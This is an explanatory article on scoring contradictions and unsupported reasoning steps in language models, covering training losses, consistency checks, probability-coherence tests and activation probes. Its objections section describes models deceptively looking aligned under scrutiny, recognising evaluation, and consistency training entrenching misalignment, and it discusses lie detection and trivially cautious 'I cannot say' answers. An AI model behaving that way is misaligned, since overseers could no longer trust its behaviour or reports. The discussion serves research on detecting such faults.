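# Penalising contradictions and unexplained reasoning steps in language models: scores, training losses and monitors

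## What is being proposed

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text one fragment at a time. Nothing in that procedure forces the sentences of an answer to agree with one another, or a conclusion to follow from the reasons given for it. A family of proposals in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, would score both faults. Developers could then train a model to lower its score, or monitor the score while the model is in use. Scoring doesn't require a set of correct answers, because anyone can check whether two statements agree without knowing which of them is true. This is also the main weakness of the idea, since a model's statements can be perfectly consistent and still be false.

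Suppose a user asks which city is the capital of Australia, and a model replies:

> Sydney is Australia's largest city, so it is the capital. The federal parliament sits in the capital. It sits in Canberra.

No two of these claims contradict each other, but if Sydney is the capital and parliament sits in the capital, then parliament cannot sit in Canberra. A penalty on contradictions would catch this. It would miss the unsupported step in the first sentence, which infers that Sydney is the capital from its size. New York and Istanbul are the largest cities in their countries, and neither is a capital. A penalty on unsupported steps is meant to catch that inference. Each fault can occur without the other, since deleting the last sentence would remove only the contradiction, and deleting the remark about Sydney's size would remove only the bad inference.

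### The terms and the general objective

A proposition is a statement that is true or false. It can come from a model's output, or a researcher can put it to the model as a yes/no question. A contradiction is a set of propositions that cannot all be true, and a contradiction score measures how strongly a set of propositions, or the probabilities a model gives them, conflict. The justificatory structure of an answer records which propositions serve as reasons for which others. Researchers usually draw it as a directed graph, with arrows from reasons to conclusions. The Sydney answer has a single arrow, from "largest city" to "capital".

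A transition score rates how much support a step gets from what precedes it, so it requires the arrows between propositions as well as the propositions themselves, which are all a contradiction score requires. A step without support is called an unexplained transition. The term also covers a step that reads well but played no part in producing later steps, which cannot be detected from the text alone.

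Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so as to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the model is doing. An auxiliary loss is an extra term in that sum. With both penalties added, the general objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda_C\, C(\theta) + \lambda_T\,\big(1 - T(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $C$ for the contradiction score and $T$ for the average transition score on a scale from 0 to 1. A high $T$ is good, so the loss counts its shortfall from 1. The developer chooses $\lambda_C$ and $\lambda_T$, which set how much each fault costs relative to failing the task.

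The same quantities can serve as a reward if their signs are reversed. In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole answers, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A reward can come from any program, including a theorem prover, whereas an auxiliary loss normally has to be a smooth function of the model's probabilities. A monitor computes the scores while people use the model and triggers a response, such as a warning or a human review, without changing the model's weights.

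The task term is there because the penalties alone cannot tell a good answer from several bad ones. Take a task loss of 1 for any answer that fails to name Canberra as the capital, and set both weights to 0.5:

| Answer | Task loss | $C$ | $1-T$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Sydney is the capital. Parliament sits in the capital. So parliament sits in Sydney." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
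| "I cannot say." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Canberra is the capital. Parliament sits in the capital. So parliament sits in Canberra." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the first column, the last three answers tie at zero. The Sydney syllogism is arguably worse than the original muddled answer, because a reader who knows nothing about Australia no longer has any sign that something is wrong.

Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, trained models on logic puzzles with a reward of this general shape. Their models write each reasoning step twice, in English and as a formula, and a solver (a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true) checks the formulas. A step counts as valid if it is compatible with the clues and its negation is not. It counts as contradictory if adding it to the clues and the earlier accepted steps leaves no possible solution. When the model's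 formal version of the clues passes the solver's initial check, the reward is

$$R = 0.15\,r_{\text{parsed}} + 0.10\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.60\,r_{\text{accuracy}} + (0.5 + 0.5\,r_{\text{accuracy}})\,(0.40\,r_{\text{novel}} + 0.30\,r_{\text{consistency}} - 0.15\,r_{\text{contra}})$$

Here $r_{\text{novel}}$ rewards valid steps that earlier steps did not already imply, and $r_{\text{consistency}}$ rewards reasoning compatible with the final solution. If every term runs from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with flawless reasoning scores 0.60, and a right answer in the correct format scores 0.85 before any credit for its reasoning. Accuracy needs this much weight because the solver uses the model's own translation of the clues. If the model mistranslates a clue, it can still reason validly from the mistake, and only the accuracy term ties the reward to the actual puzzle.

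The contradiction penalty worked poorly without the novelty reward. On a benchmark of "who owns the zebra" puzzles, one of the models that Ali and colleagues trained solved 73.7% with the full reward. It solved 66.1% when they removed both the novelty reward and the contradiction penalty, and 61.4% when they removed the novelty reward but kept the penalty. In that last condition, the failed attempts even contained more contradictions, 6.8 per hundred steps against 2.5. Ali and colleagues suggest that a penalty discourages bad steps without pointing to good ones. They ran this three-way comparison on only one model and one benchmark, so the result may not generalise.

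### Four places to look

The faults a score can find depend on where the developer looks for inconsistency. One option is to compare answers to different questions. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, did this with judge models, which are language models that grade the output of other models. They gave six judges 500 scenarios and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each judge assessed the scenarios against a set of rules together and, in separate calls, against each rule alone. Breaking any one rule counts as breaking the set, so the verdict on the set should match the harshest verdict on any single rule. The verdicts failed to match in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules and 40–80% with all 57. In one scenario, a chatbot had told a parent that melatonin is generally safe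 for a 10-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against regulated advice, but none when given the full set.

Some of that growth comes from random errors adding up across rules. A judge that wrongly flags each rule 1% of the time, independently, will flag at least one of 57 rules in about 44% of scenarios. But random errors would not shift the verdicts on individual rules in one direction, and Liao and colleagues found that nearly all the significant shifts were toward leniency in the full set. When the judges wrote a verdict on each rule before the overall verdict in the same response, the rule verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the overall one, so a contradiction score limited to single responses would have detected almost nothing. The mismatch between whole-set and single-rule verdicts also does not show which is right. Liao and colleagues trained one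 judge to match its whole-set verdicts to its single-rule verdicts, but they consider the opposite direction equally valid.

A developer can also look for contradictions within a single chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. For *AbductionBench*, a test of how well models infer explanations from evidence, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate such texts on thirteen traits. One of these is *unresolved* contradiction, and backtracking is a separate trait. The word "unresolved" matters because a penalty on every contradiction would also punish good reasoning, such as when a model writes "the answer is 4" and then corrects itself with "no, I forgot a term, it is 5".

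The chain and the final answer can also disagree. Ali and colleagues check whether the formal steps and the final solution can both be true under the puzzle's structural rules. This tests only compatibility, so reasoning written afterwards to fit a conclusion passes easily. Salimi and colleagues therefore treat the written reasoning as another output, not as a record of internal computation. Testing faithfulness, meaning whether the stated reasoning reflects what produced the answer, requires an intervention. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Position*, which is to change the feature of the prompt that the chain treats as decisive and see whether the answer changes as the chain implies.

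The last comparison, meant to detect lies, is between a model's output and its activations, the intermediate numbers its layers compute to produce each word. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, assembled test settings in which models generate statements they believe to be false. Such statements may be consistent with one another and with the surrounding reasoning, in which case a score based only on the text would miss them. Comparing them with the activations could still reveal the lies if researchers can decode the activations, but it would not catch a falsehood that the model encodes as true.

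### Who wants this, and for what

The forum post *Automating Consistency*, which its author calls a quick thought, addresses a failure familiar to early chatbot users: a model that has said something false may defend it with more nonsense. The post's example is an argument about the film *Avatar 2* between a user and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney. Human raters can mark such behaviour down, and the author wants to automate the marking.

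The procedure first prompts the model for true statements, then for the support behind each one. A program removes the conversation and asks the model whether a supporting statement is true. It asks separately whether that statement, if true, would support the original claim. A "no" to either question subtracts a large penalty from the original output's score, and the model is then trained on the penalised scores. The same checks are applied to the supporting statements, to the support the model gives for those, and so on recursively. Another suggestion is to alternate these queries with ones about whether an output fits a set of preferred values, in the hope that the recursion would embed those values more deeply.

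The first query would reveal no problem with the Sydney answer, since Sydney is the country's largest city. The result of the second depends on how the model interprets "support". A country's largest city is more likely to be its capital, so a model could reasonably answer "yes" even though the step proves nothing. The number of queries is also a concern. With three supports per claim, four levels of the tree contain 120 supporting statements and require 240 queries, and the post gives no rule for when to stop. A more fundamental limitation is that the same model makes the claims and checks them. Removing the context exposes claims that the model makes only under conversational pressure, which was the complaint about Bing, but it doesn't expose a misconception that the model repeats in every context.

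A second post, *llm coherentization as an obvious low hanging fruit to try*, proposes generating many variants of a prompt, rather than using propositions, and fine-tuning the model to respond alike to all of them. Two such variants are "Alice and Bob are talking together" and "Bob and Alice are talking together". The training signal would be either the KL divergence between the outputs, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, or the distance between the activations. The author hopes this would make the persona more predictable, help the model generalise better from what it has learned, and even lead to better treatment of the AI's own preferences. The author gives most weight, however, to the argument that if AI systems may one day reflect on their values and unify them in a way that kills everyone, it is better to start that process early and make it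 gradual, while people can still notice the warning signs.

One commenter doubted that the training would change the behaviour that matters, rather than just make the output more uniform on the surface. The commenter proposed training a small open model to have matching activations on paraphrases, then testing whether it resists jailbreaks (prompts built to get around its safety training) without having trained on any. Another commenter objected to the goal itself, arguing that future AI systems are dangerous largely because they are coherent, so the research would let people study such systems earlier but also bring them about earlier. This commenter would use the method to build models for study but not for products. The two objections are in tension, since training that only makes the output more uniform on the surface would be unlikely to produce a more dangerous system.

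Consistency training means training a model to behave alike across related inputs, mostly without correct labels. Laboratories already do it for less speculative reasons. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that fixed sets of model answers become outdated, because the guidelines behind them change or because the answers come from an older and weaker model. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) distinguishes methods that match output text from methods that match activations, and adds two new internal targets. Oesterheld has a different motive, and in a preliminary experiment considers consistency as a measure of philosophical competence and perhaps eventually a training target for it. Philosophy has no agreed answer key, so agreement between a model's answers to equivalent questions is one of the few things a program can count.

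### The Pres framework

Pres and colleagues make the most general case in a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They argue that standard training grades each answer by itself, while some faults exist only across several answers. Their leading example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each reply may look sensible alone, and the fault shows only when two users with opposite opinions ask the same question and get opposite answers.

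They therefore define a consistency function $\phi$ over a group of related inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and the model's outputs $y_1,\dots,y_n$, and aim to raise its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{1:n}\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{1:n})}\big[\phi(x_{1:n},\,y_{1:n})\big]$$

In the simplest cases, $\phi$ encodes the rule that if the inputs stand in relation $R$, the outputs must stand in relation $S$. $\phi$ equals 0 when the rule holds and −1 when the outputs break it. For sycophancy, $R$ is "same question, different user opinion" and $S$ is "equivalent answers".

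In the paper's factual example, a model has learned, as a new fact, that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and should then reject the contradictory claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. But Meiji had successors, and both statements are false. The rule as written requires opposite answers to any two contradictory statements, so a model that truthfully answers "false" to both scores −1, while one that accepts the first and rejects the second scores 0. A better rule would forbid answering "true" to both statements but allow answering "false" to both. A model that answers "false" to everything would then pass, unless the test also pairs statements with their negations.

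Pres and colleagues describe three ways to impose $\phi$ alongside an ordinary training objective $\mathcal{L}$, which they write as a quantity to maximise. A hard constraint allows only models that never break the rule. Ordinary gradient training generally cannot enforce this, so in practice a developer discards outputs that break the rule as the model generates them. A soft penalty maximises $\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\phi]$, which is the general objective with its signs reversed, and reinforcement learning can optimise it with $\phi$ as the reward. A projection finds the distribution of outputs that obeys the rule and is closest to the model's present one, then pulls the model toward it. (Their printed formula adds the distance where it should subtract it, but the accompanying text is clear.) The usual shortcut is to sample answers, keep those that satisfy $\phi$, and fine-tune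 the model on them.

The choice matters for safety because a model can meet a constraint on average and still violate it badly on single examples, as *Every Sample Counts* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning under constraints, notes. A fixed penalty is even less precise because it applies one preset weight to inputs that may need very different amounts of enforcement. A model that is consistent on a thousand trivia questions but contradicts itself about one drug dose could therefore appear to be making excellent progress under a soft contradiction penalty.

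The framework also covers what a model says about itself. *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores whether a model's stated rule predicts its behaviour and trains the model on the result. If a model says it refuses a type of request but then complies, training can either make it refuse or relax the stated rule until the rule predicts compliance. Both changes earn a high score, although they are opposites from a safety standpoint. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, differs from the other examples Pres and colleagues give because someone has to supply the correct answers.

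They raise several objections to their own framework. It may just move the difficulty into writing $\phi$. They reply that judging whether two answers agree is easier than producing a good answer, which is plausible for paraphrases but less so for the Japanese emperors. A model may also avoid contradiction trivially, by giving over-cautious answers like "I cannot say" in the table above or the same answer to every question. To prevent this, they recommend joint training with objectives that reward helpfulness and specificity, or a limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point. They leave open how much useful flexibility consistency training would remove. They also concede that scale has often made hand-designed structure obsolete, though they would put the structure in the training objective rather than the architecture.

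The conceptual objections are harder to answer. If human ratings define $\phi$, models can learn to produce explanations that sound consistent but aren't. Strong pressure toward consistency might encourage a model to form a stable representation of itself, which could help it recognise when it is under evaluation. The model might also become consistent by adopting a coherent but unsafe policy, such as looking aligned under scrutiny. Africa and Mani (2026) report in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that this kind of training can strengthen bad behaviour already present. Pres and colleagues answer that a model trained to describe itself faithfully might report its deceptive intent. That assumes the training produced faithful descriptions, but the training can only reward agreement on the prompts that someone thought to test. A model that behaves well on all of those prompts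 and describes itself as well behaved would get a perfect score, even if it behaved badly on other prompts.

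## Scoring contradictions among a model's answers

The designer of a consistency function has to decide which statements to compare and what counts as a contradiction. A program then collects propositions, gets a yes/no answer or a probability for each, checks those values against a logical rule, and combines the results into one number, so errors in the early steps affect the final score.

One way to collect propositions is to split a finished answer into separate claims, usually with the help of another language model. This is hard to do well, because a careless split can create a contradiction that the answer doesn't contain. For example, "Critics say the vaccine causes autism, but it does not" is consistent, but dropping "critics say" yields the claims "the vaccine causes autism" and "the vaccine does not cause autism".

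The program can also start from one question and generate others whose answers must be consistent with the answer to the first. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, had GPT-4o write the negation of a forecasting question, or join two questions into one about "P and Q". They used a second language-model call to reject questions that lacked the intended logical form. With generated questions, a model cannot lower its score just by making fewer claims.

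If the developer can see the model's word probabilities, the probability of a proposition is the share that goes to "yes":

$$P(A) = \frac{p(\text{yes})}{p(\text{yes}) + p(\text{no})}$$

Otherwise the program asks the model to state a probability, or repeats the question and counts the answers. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, gives another estimate. These methods can disagree. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) points out that a language model has no single probability for an answer, so a violation found with one method may not appear with another.

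### Comparing claims two at a time

A natural language inference (NLI) model reads two sentences and estimates whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. The simplest contradiction score for $n$ claims $s_1,\dots,s_n$ averages its contradiction probabilities:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} p_{\text{contra}}(s_i, s_j)$$

The sum counts each pair in both orders because the classifier can give different results when the sentences are swapped. Averaging can hide rare contradictions, since one clear contradiction among 20 otherwise compatible claims gives a score of only about 0.005. Taking the maximum instead would expose them, but a single classifier error could then determine the score.

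The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of claims. A text with 20 claims has 190 pairs, and one with 200 claims has 19,900. If a classifier wrongly found a contradiction in 1% of compatible pairs, the shorter text would produce about two false alarms and the longer one about 199. A program that counted flagged pairs would rate long documents as contradictory mainly because they are long.

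Vague claims cause the opposite problem. "Sydney may be the capital" doesn't contradict "Canberra may be the capital", so a correct classifier finds no contradiction. A model trained to lower this score could do so by adding "may" to every sentence.

Even a perfect classifier would miss some contradictions, because a set of claims can be impossible without any two of them conflicting. Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, give the example of a model that says a sparrow is a bird and a bird has feet, but denies that a sparrow has feet. The logical form is {A, A implies B, not B}:

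- A and "A implies B" can both be true, if B is true.
- A and "not B" can both be true, if the implication is false.
- "A implies B" and "not B" can both be true, if A is false.

The three statements cannot all be true. A real NLI model might still flag the sparrow example, because it learned in training that birds have feet and can in effect supply the missing premise. That won't help when the premise is specific to the text, as in "The meeting is on Tuesday. Tuesday meetings are in room 4. The meeting is not in room 4."

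Checking triples as well would still miss some contradictions. If a model says that Ann is older than Ben, Ben than Carl, Carl than Dina, and Dina than Ann, the four claims cannot all be true, but any three of them are consistent. For any fixed group size, a longer circle of names creates a contradiction that the check misses. A logic solver can test the whole set at once, provided the sentences are first translated correctly into formulas.

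Joint contradictions can also result from rounding. Suppose a model has good evidence that exactly one of A, "A implies B" and "not B" is false, but no evidence about which one. It should give each a probability of 2/3, and those probabilities are coherent. If the scoring program converts every probability above 50% to "yes", the model appears to assert all three. A score based on yes/no answers would therefore penalise the model for sensible uncertainty.

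### The cheapest repair

A contradiction can be scored by how much the model would have to take back to resolve it. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) weighted each answer by the model's rescaled confidence and gave each logical rule its own weight. A solver then looked for the assignment of true and false that minimised the total weight of the answers contradicted and rules broken, a problem known as weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability).

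In a poodle version of the sparrow example, a model's answers are that a poodle is a dog (weight 0.9) and that a poodle has no tail (0.6), and the rule that dogs have tails has weight 0.8. These three statements can't all be true, so at least one has to be dropped. Dropping the answer that a poodle has no tail removes the least weight, 0.6. The minimum total weight that has to be dropped is a joint contradiction score, since it is zero only when all the statements are consistent.

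Kassner and colleagues use a simpler measure, the share of applicable rules that the answers break. A rule of the form "if X is a dog, X has a tail" applies only when the model has said that X is a dog. They tested Macaw, a question-answering model of the time, on 12,525 simple sentences about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 rules such as "dogs have tails" and "nothing is both a bird and a fish". Macaw's raw answers satisfied 72.5% of the applicable rules, and the answers repaired by the solver satisfied 96.0%. Accuracy rose too, but the test favoured the solver. Macaw accepted nearly every true sentence along with many absurd ones, including "a poodle is a bathroom", and rules that forbid overlapping categories are good at removing such errors.

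The solver also made mistakes, such as reversing Macaw's correct answer that a rat is not a cat. Macaw had also answered that rats have tails and catch mice. Each of these answers counted as weak evidence for "cat", and together they outweighed the strong rule against it. The result therefore depends on how many rules someone happened to write about each subject, as well as on their weights. The share-of-rules measure also fails when a model answers "no" to everything, since those answers trigger none of the rules.

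Writing rules by hand doesn't scale, so Mitchell and colleagues' ConCoRD uses an NLI model to estimate them from the answers. The base model generates several answers to each question, a small model turns each question and answer into a statement, and the NLI model checks for entailments and contradictions between statements. The solver then chooses one answer per question to maximise the product of the chosen answers' odds, $p/(1-p)$, multiplied, for each broken relation, by one minus the NLI model's confidence in that relation.

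In their example, a model's top answer is Tbilisi for both the capital of Georgia and the capital of Afghanistan. Suppose the model gives Tbilisi 90% for Georgia, but for Afghanistan gives Tbilisi 60% and Kabul 40%, and the NLI model is 95% confident that the two Tbilisi answers conflict. Choosing Tbilisi twice scores $9 \times 1.5 \times 0.05 \approx 0.7$. Choosing Tbilisi for Georgia and Kabul for Afghanistan scores $9 \times 0.67 = 6$, so the method chooses Kabul for Afghanistan. Two countries could logically share a capital, so the contradiction comes from common sense that the NLI model has learned. This makes the method more useful but also harder to audit.

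On BeliefBank's sentences about animals and plants, ConCoRD raised the consistency of one Macaw model from 83.5% to 92.0%. Using the hand-collected rules instead of the NLI model's estimates raised consistency to 93.4%, but gave lower accuracy than ConCoRD did with the estimates. The NLI model that worked best on general knowledge questions was the worst of three on BeliefBank, and Mitchell and colleagues could not say what makes an NLI model suit a task.

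In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) mapped how a model's answers actually depend on one another, whereas constraint graphs describe how they should. They edited a model's weights to change one answer and recorded which other answers changed with it. Many of the resulting links made no sense. Their models, which had about 100 million parameters, gave matching answers to paraphrases of a question less than 70% of the time. All these results are old, and today's models are vastly larger. The distinction between expected and actual dependence still matters, because a model's answers can satisfy every rule in a constraint graph without depending on one another internally.

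### Violations of the probability axioms

Probabilities allow finer checks than yes/no answers do. Let A be "a storm hits tomorrow" and B be "the ferry is cancelled", and suppose a model gives

$$P(A) = 0.9, \qquad P(B \mid A) = 0.9, \qquad P(B) = 0.3$$

The first two numbers imply that the storm and the cancellation both happen with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so $P(B)$, the probability of cancellation, must be at least 0.81. The model's answer is 0.51 below that minimum. As with the sparrow, the contradiction appears only when all three numbers are taken together.

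The shortfall is the amount a trader could win from the model without risk. Suppose the model will buy or sell tickets that pay one dollar if an event occurs, each priced at the probability it gives that event. A trader buys a ticket on B for 30 cents and sells one on "A and B" for 81 cents, keeping 51 cents. (The trader can build the "A and B" ticket from bets on A and on B given A.) If both events happen, the payouts cancel. If the ferry is cancelled without a storm, the trader gains another dollar. The trader therefore makes at least 51 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

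Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wanted a way to find errors when nobody knows the right answers, and forecasts of the future are an obvious case. They gave each of four checks its own formula, and counted a violation above 0.2 as strong. These are their rates of strong violations, which are now historical:

| Check | Size of violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
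|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Distance of $P(A) + P(\text{not } A)$ from 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Largest gap between any two wordings | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | $(1-\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between forecasts and years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Square root of the gap between $P(A \mid B)P(B)$ and $P(B \mid A)P(A)$ | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The monotonicity questions were about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Everest. Random variation explained few of the strong violations. Fluri and colleagues found less than a fifth as many when they repeated identical questions instead of paraphrasing them.

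GPT-4 improved greatly on every check except Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complicated checks would keep exposing errors as models advance. But the formula for the Bayes check exaggerates the contrast because it takes a square root. A gap of 0.04 counts as strong on that check, whereas the negation check requires 0.2.

Reducing violations on one check didn't reduce them on the others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and answer both together, strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

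Paleka and colleagues put all the checks into one unit, the trader's guaranteed profit. Their market pays according to logarithms: someone who moves the price of a true statement from $p_0$ to $p$ earns $\log p - \log p_0$. Suppose the model gives probability $a$ to a statement and $b$ to its negation. The trader moves these prices to $p$ and $1-p$, which at least are consistent, and earns

$$2\log p - \log\big(a(1-b)\big) \quad \text{if the statement is true,}$$

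$$2\log(1-p) - \log\big((1-a)b\big) \quad \text{if it is false.}$$

The best guarantee comes from choosing $p$ so that the two are equal, which gives a profit of

$$V = -2\log\Big(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)b}\Big)$$

The profit is zero exactly when $a + b = 1$. For probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, it is about 0.01, and the repaired prices are 0.45 and 0.55. For 0.89 and 0.01, whose sum is also 0.1 away from 1, it is about 0.06. The larger penalty seems right, since at least one of those forecasts is far too confident, giving only 1% to an event with a true chance of 11%.

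Paleka and colleagues fail a model on a group of questions only when the profit reaches 0.01, so trivial noise doesn't count. They ran ten checks, covering negation, paraphrase, implication, "and", "or" and several rules for conditional probability. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of 2024, failed between 18% and 66% of the groups, depending on the check and the source of the questions. It failed more than half of the groups for negation and paraphrase, the simplest checks.

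A forecaster that knows nothing can pass many of these checks by always answering 50%, the numerical equivalent of "may". Paleka and colleagues note that this answer passes negation, paraphrase and one of the conditional checks. Working through their list of ten conditions shows that it passes seven and fails the three that multiply probabilities or add up exclusive cases. For example, if $P(A)$ and $P(B \mid A)$ are both 0.5, the probability of "A and B" should be 0.25, but the forecaster gives 0.5.

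### How inconsistent current models are

The most careful recent measurement comes from Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, who tested seven current models on the law of total probability. In one type of problem, a model reads reports from a news source along with the source's track record. Separate conversations ask how likely the reported claim is, how likely the source is to be careful or careless, and how likely the claim would be in each case. If $X$ is the claim and $z$ runs over the two kinds of source, the answers should satisfy

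$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

Potash measures the gap between the two sides in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. If the model also gave a 50% chance of cancellation without a storm, the ferry example would have a gap of about 2.7.

A gap might only mean that the model's answers vary with wording, so Potash asked some of the questions in three wordings. Averaging three answers leaves a third of the wording variance, $\hat\sigma^2$, and subtracting this gives the persistent part:

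$$\text{persistent gap}^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average gap for test case $i$ over the three wordings. Potash's results are as follows:

| Model | Mean gap | Wording noise | Persistent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
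| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The best two models missed by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini look identical in the first column, but averaging over several wordings would remove most of GLM's gap and less than half of Gemini's. DeepSeek was nearly exact on most problems and badly off on a few. Its persistent gap exceeds its mean gap because the persistent gap is a root mean square, which gives extra weight to large errors.

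The first column is based on only 90 problems, so the estimates are quite uncertain. The persistent gap is clearly above zero only for GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku, though Opus's could be as high as 0.14. Longer reasoning didn't help, as the two most coherent models wrote the shortest reasoning.

Difficulty depended heavily on the type of problem. When a synthetic problem stated every number, leaving only a calculation, no model's mean gap exceeded 0.055. When the text used phrases like "most sources are careful" and the claim had several linked parts, Haiku's mean gap reached 0.80, equivalent to the difference between 50% and 69%. Almost everywhere, the models passed simple checks, such as whether the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1.

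Models did worse on other 2026 tests, even on elementary rules. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes a test of the conjunction rule, that "A and B" cannot be more likely than A. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke it in English, but Mistral Large broke it 10% of the time. All five models tested got the order backwards in 28–33% of cases on questions where a probability should only rise or only fall as some quantity increases.

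*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rewords logic questions from templates. GPT-5.4's consistency was 86% on basic propositional logic but only 50% on nested negations. Explicit reasoning made it more consistent on nested negations, but so much less consistent on questions about "all" and "some" that its overall consistency didn't improve. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) reads probabilities directly from the model instead of asking for them. It found larger models less consistent on some rules, but warns against concluding that they reason worse.

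Some of these failures may come from how the questions are worded. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) notes that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement. A model that answers "yes" to both that question and "Is it correct that…?" will look contradictory, even though it may only have been agreeing both times. The paper uses "Is it false that…?" to avoid this.

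A deeper difficulty is that a rule can legitimately mean something different when read alongside other rules, just as lawyers routinely interpret a clause in light of the whole text. Liao and colleagues found that judge models were more lenient when they saw all the rules together. Making the judges give a verdict on every rule first reduced the mismatch for three of the six but increased it for two. When Liao and colleagues used an automated procedure to rewrite the rules, it added explicit priorities and exemptions. For the one judge they tested this on, the two best rewrites made 17.8% and 21.4% of scenarios newly consistent, and each made about 4% newly inconsistent. The judge had not changed, so part of what the score had counted as the model's contradiction was ambiguity in the rules.

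## Scoring contradictions inside the model

When a model's answers are consistent but false, its activations may still hold more accurate information. A model trained on human writing may repeat a popular misconception because people usually do, and one trained on human ratings may write whatever raters like. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed ignoring the output and searching the activations for a feature with the logical properties truth should have.

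The activations at one word form a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. If a model distinguishes true statements from false ones, the points for true statements may lie further along some direction. A linear probe measures how far a point lies along one direction and converts this into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers normally find the direction from examples labelled true or false. Burns and colleagues wanted a method for questions that nobody can label, so they used a consistency rule instead.

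### Contrast-Consistent Search

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) starts from a set of yes/no questions. It turns each question $q_i$ into a pair of texts, $x_i^+$ ("Is Sydney the capital of Australia? Yes") and $x_i^-$ ("Is Sydney the capital of Australia? No"), exactly one of which is true. The model processes both texts, and CCS records the activations $\phi$ at the last word of each. The model generates no text, and its weights don't change.

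The most obvious difference between the two texts is the final word, which is a problem. A probe that detected only this word could give 1 to every "Yes" text and 0 to every "No" text. It would be perfectly consistent, and it would be answering "yes" to every question. CCS therefore subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts, $\mu^+$, from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts:

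$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

The probe is $p(x) = \sigma(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b)$, where $\theta$ is the direction, $b$ is an offset and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses $\theta$ and $b$ to minimise

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2 \Big)$$

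The first term is a contradiction score for negation, since it is zero only when the two probabilities sum to 1. Alone, it would accept a probe that always gives 0.5, like the forecaster who knows nothing. The second term rules that out by requiring one of the two probabilities to be near zero. Alone, it would accept a probe that calls both texts false. Some values show how the terms work together:

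| Probe's response to a pair | $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both true | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Leaning "yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Firm "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm "no" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

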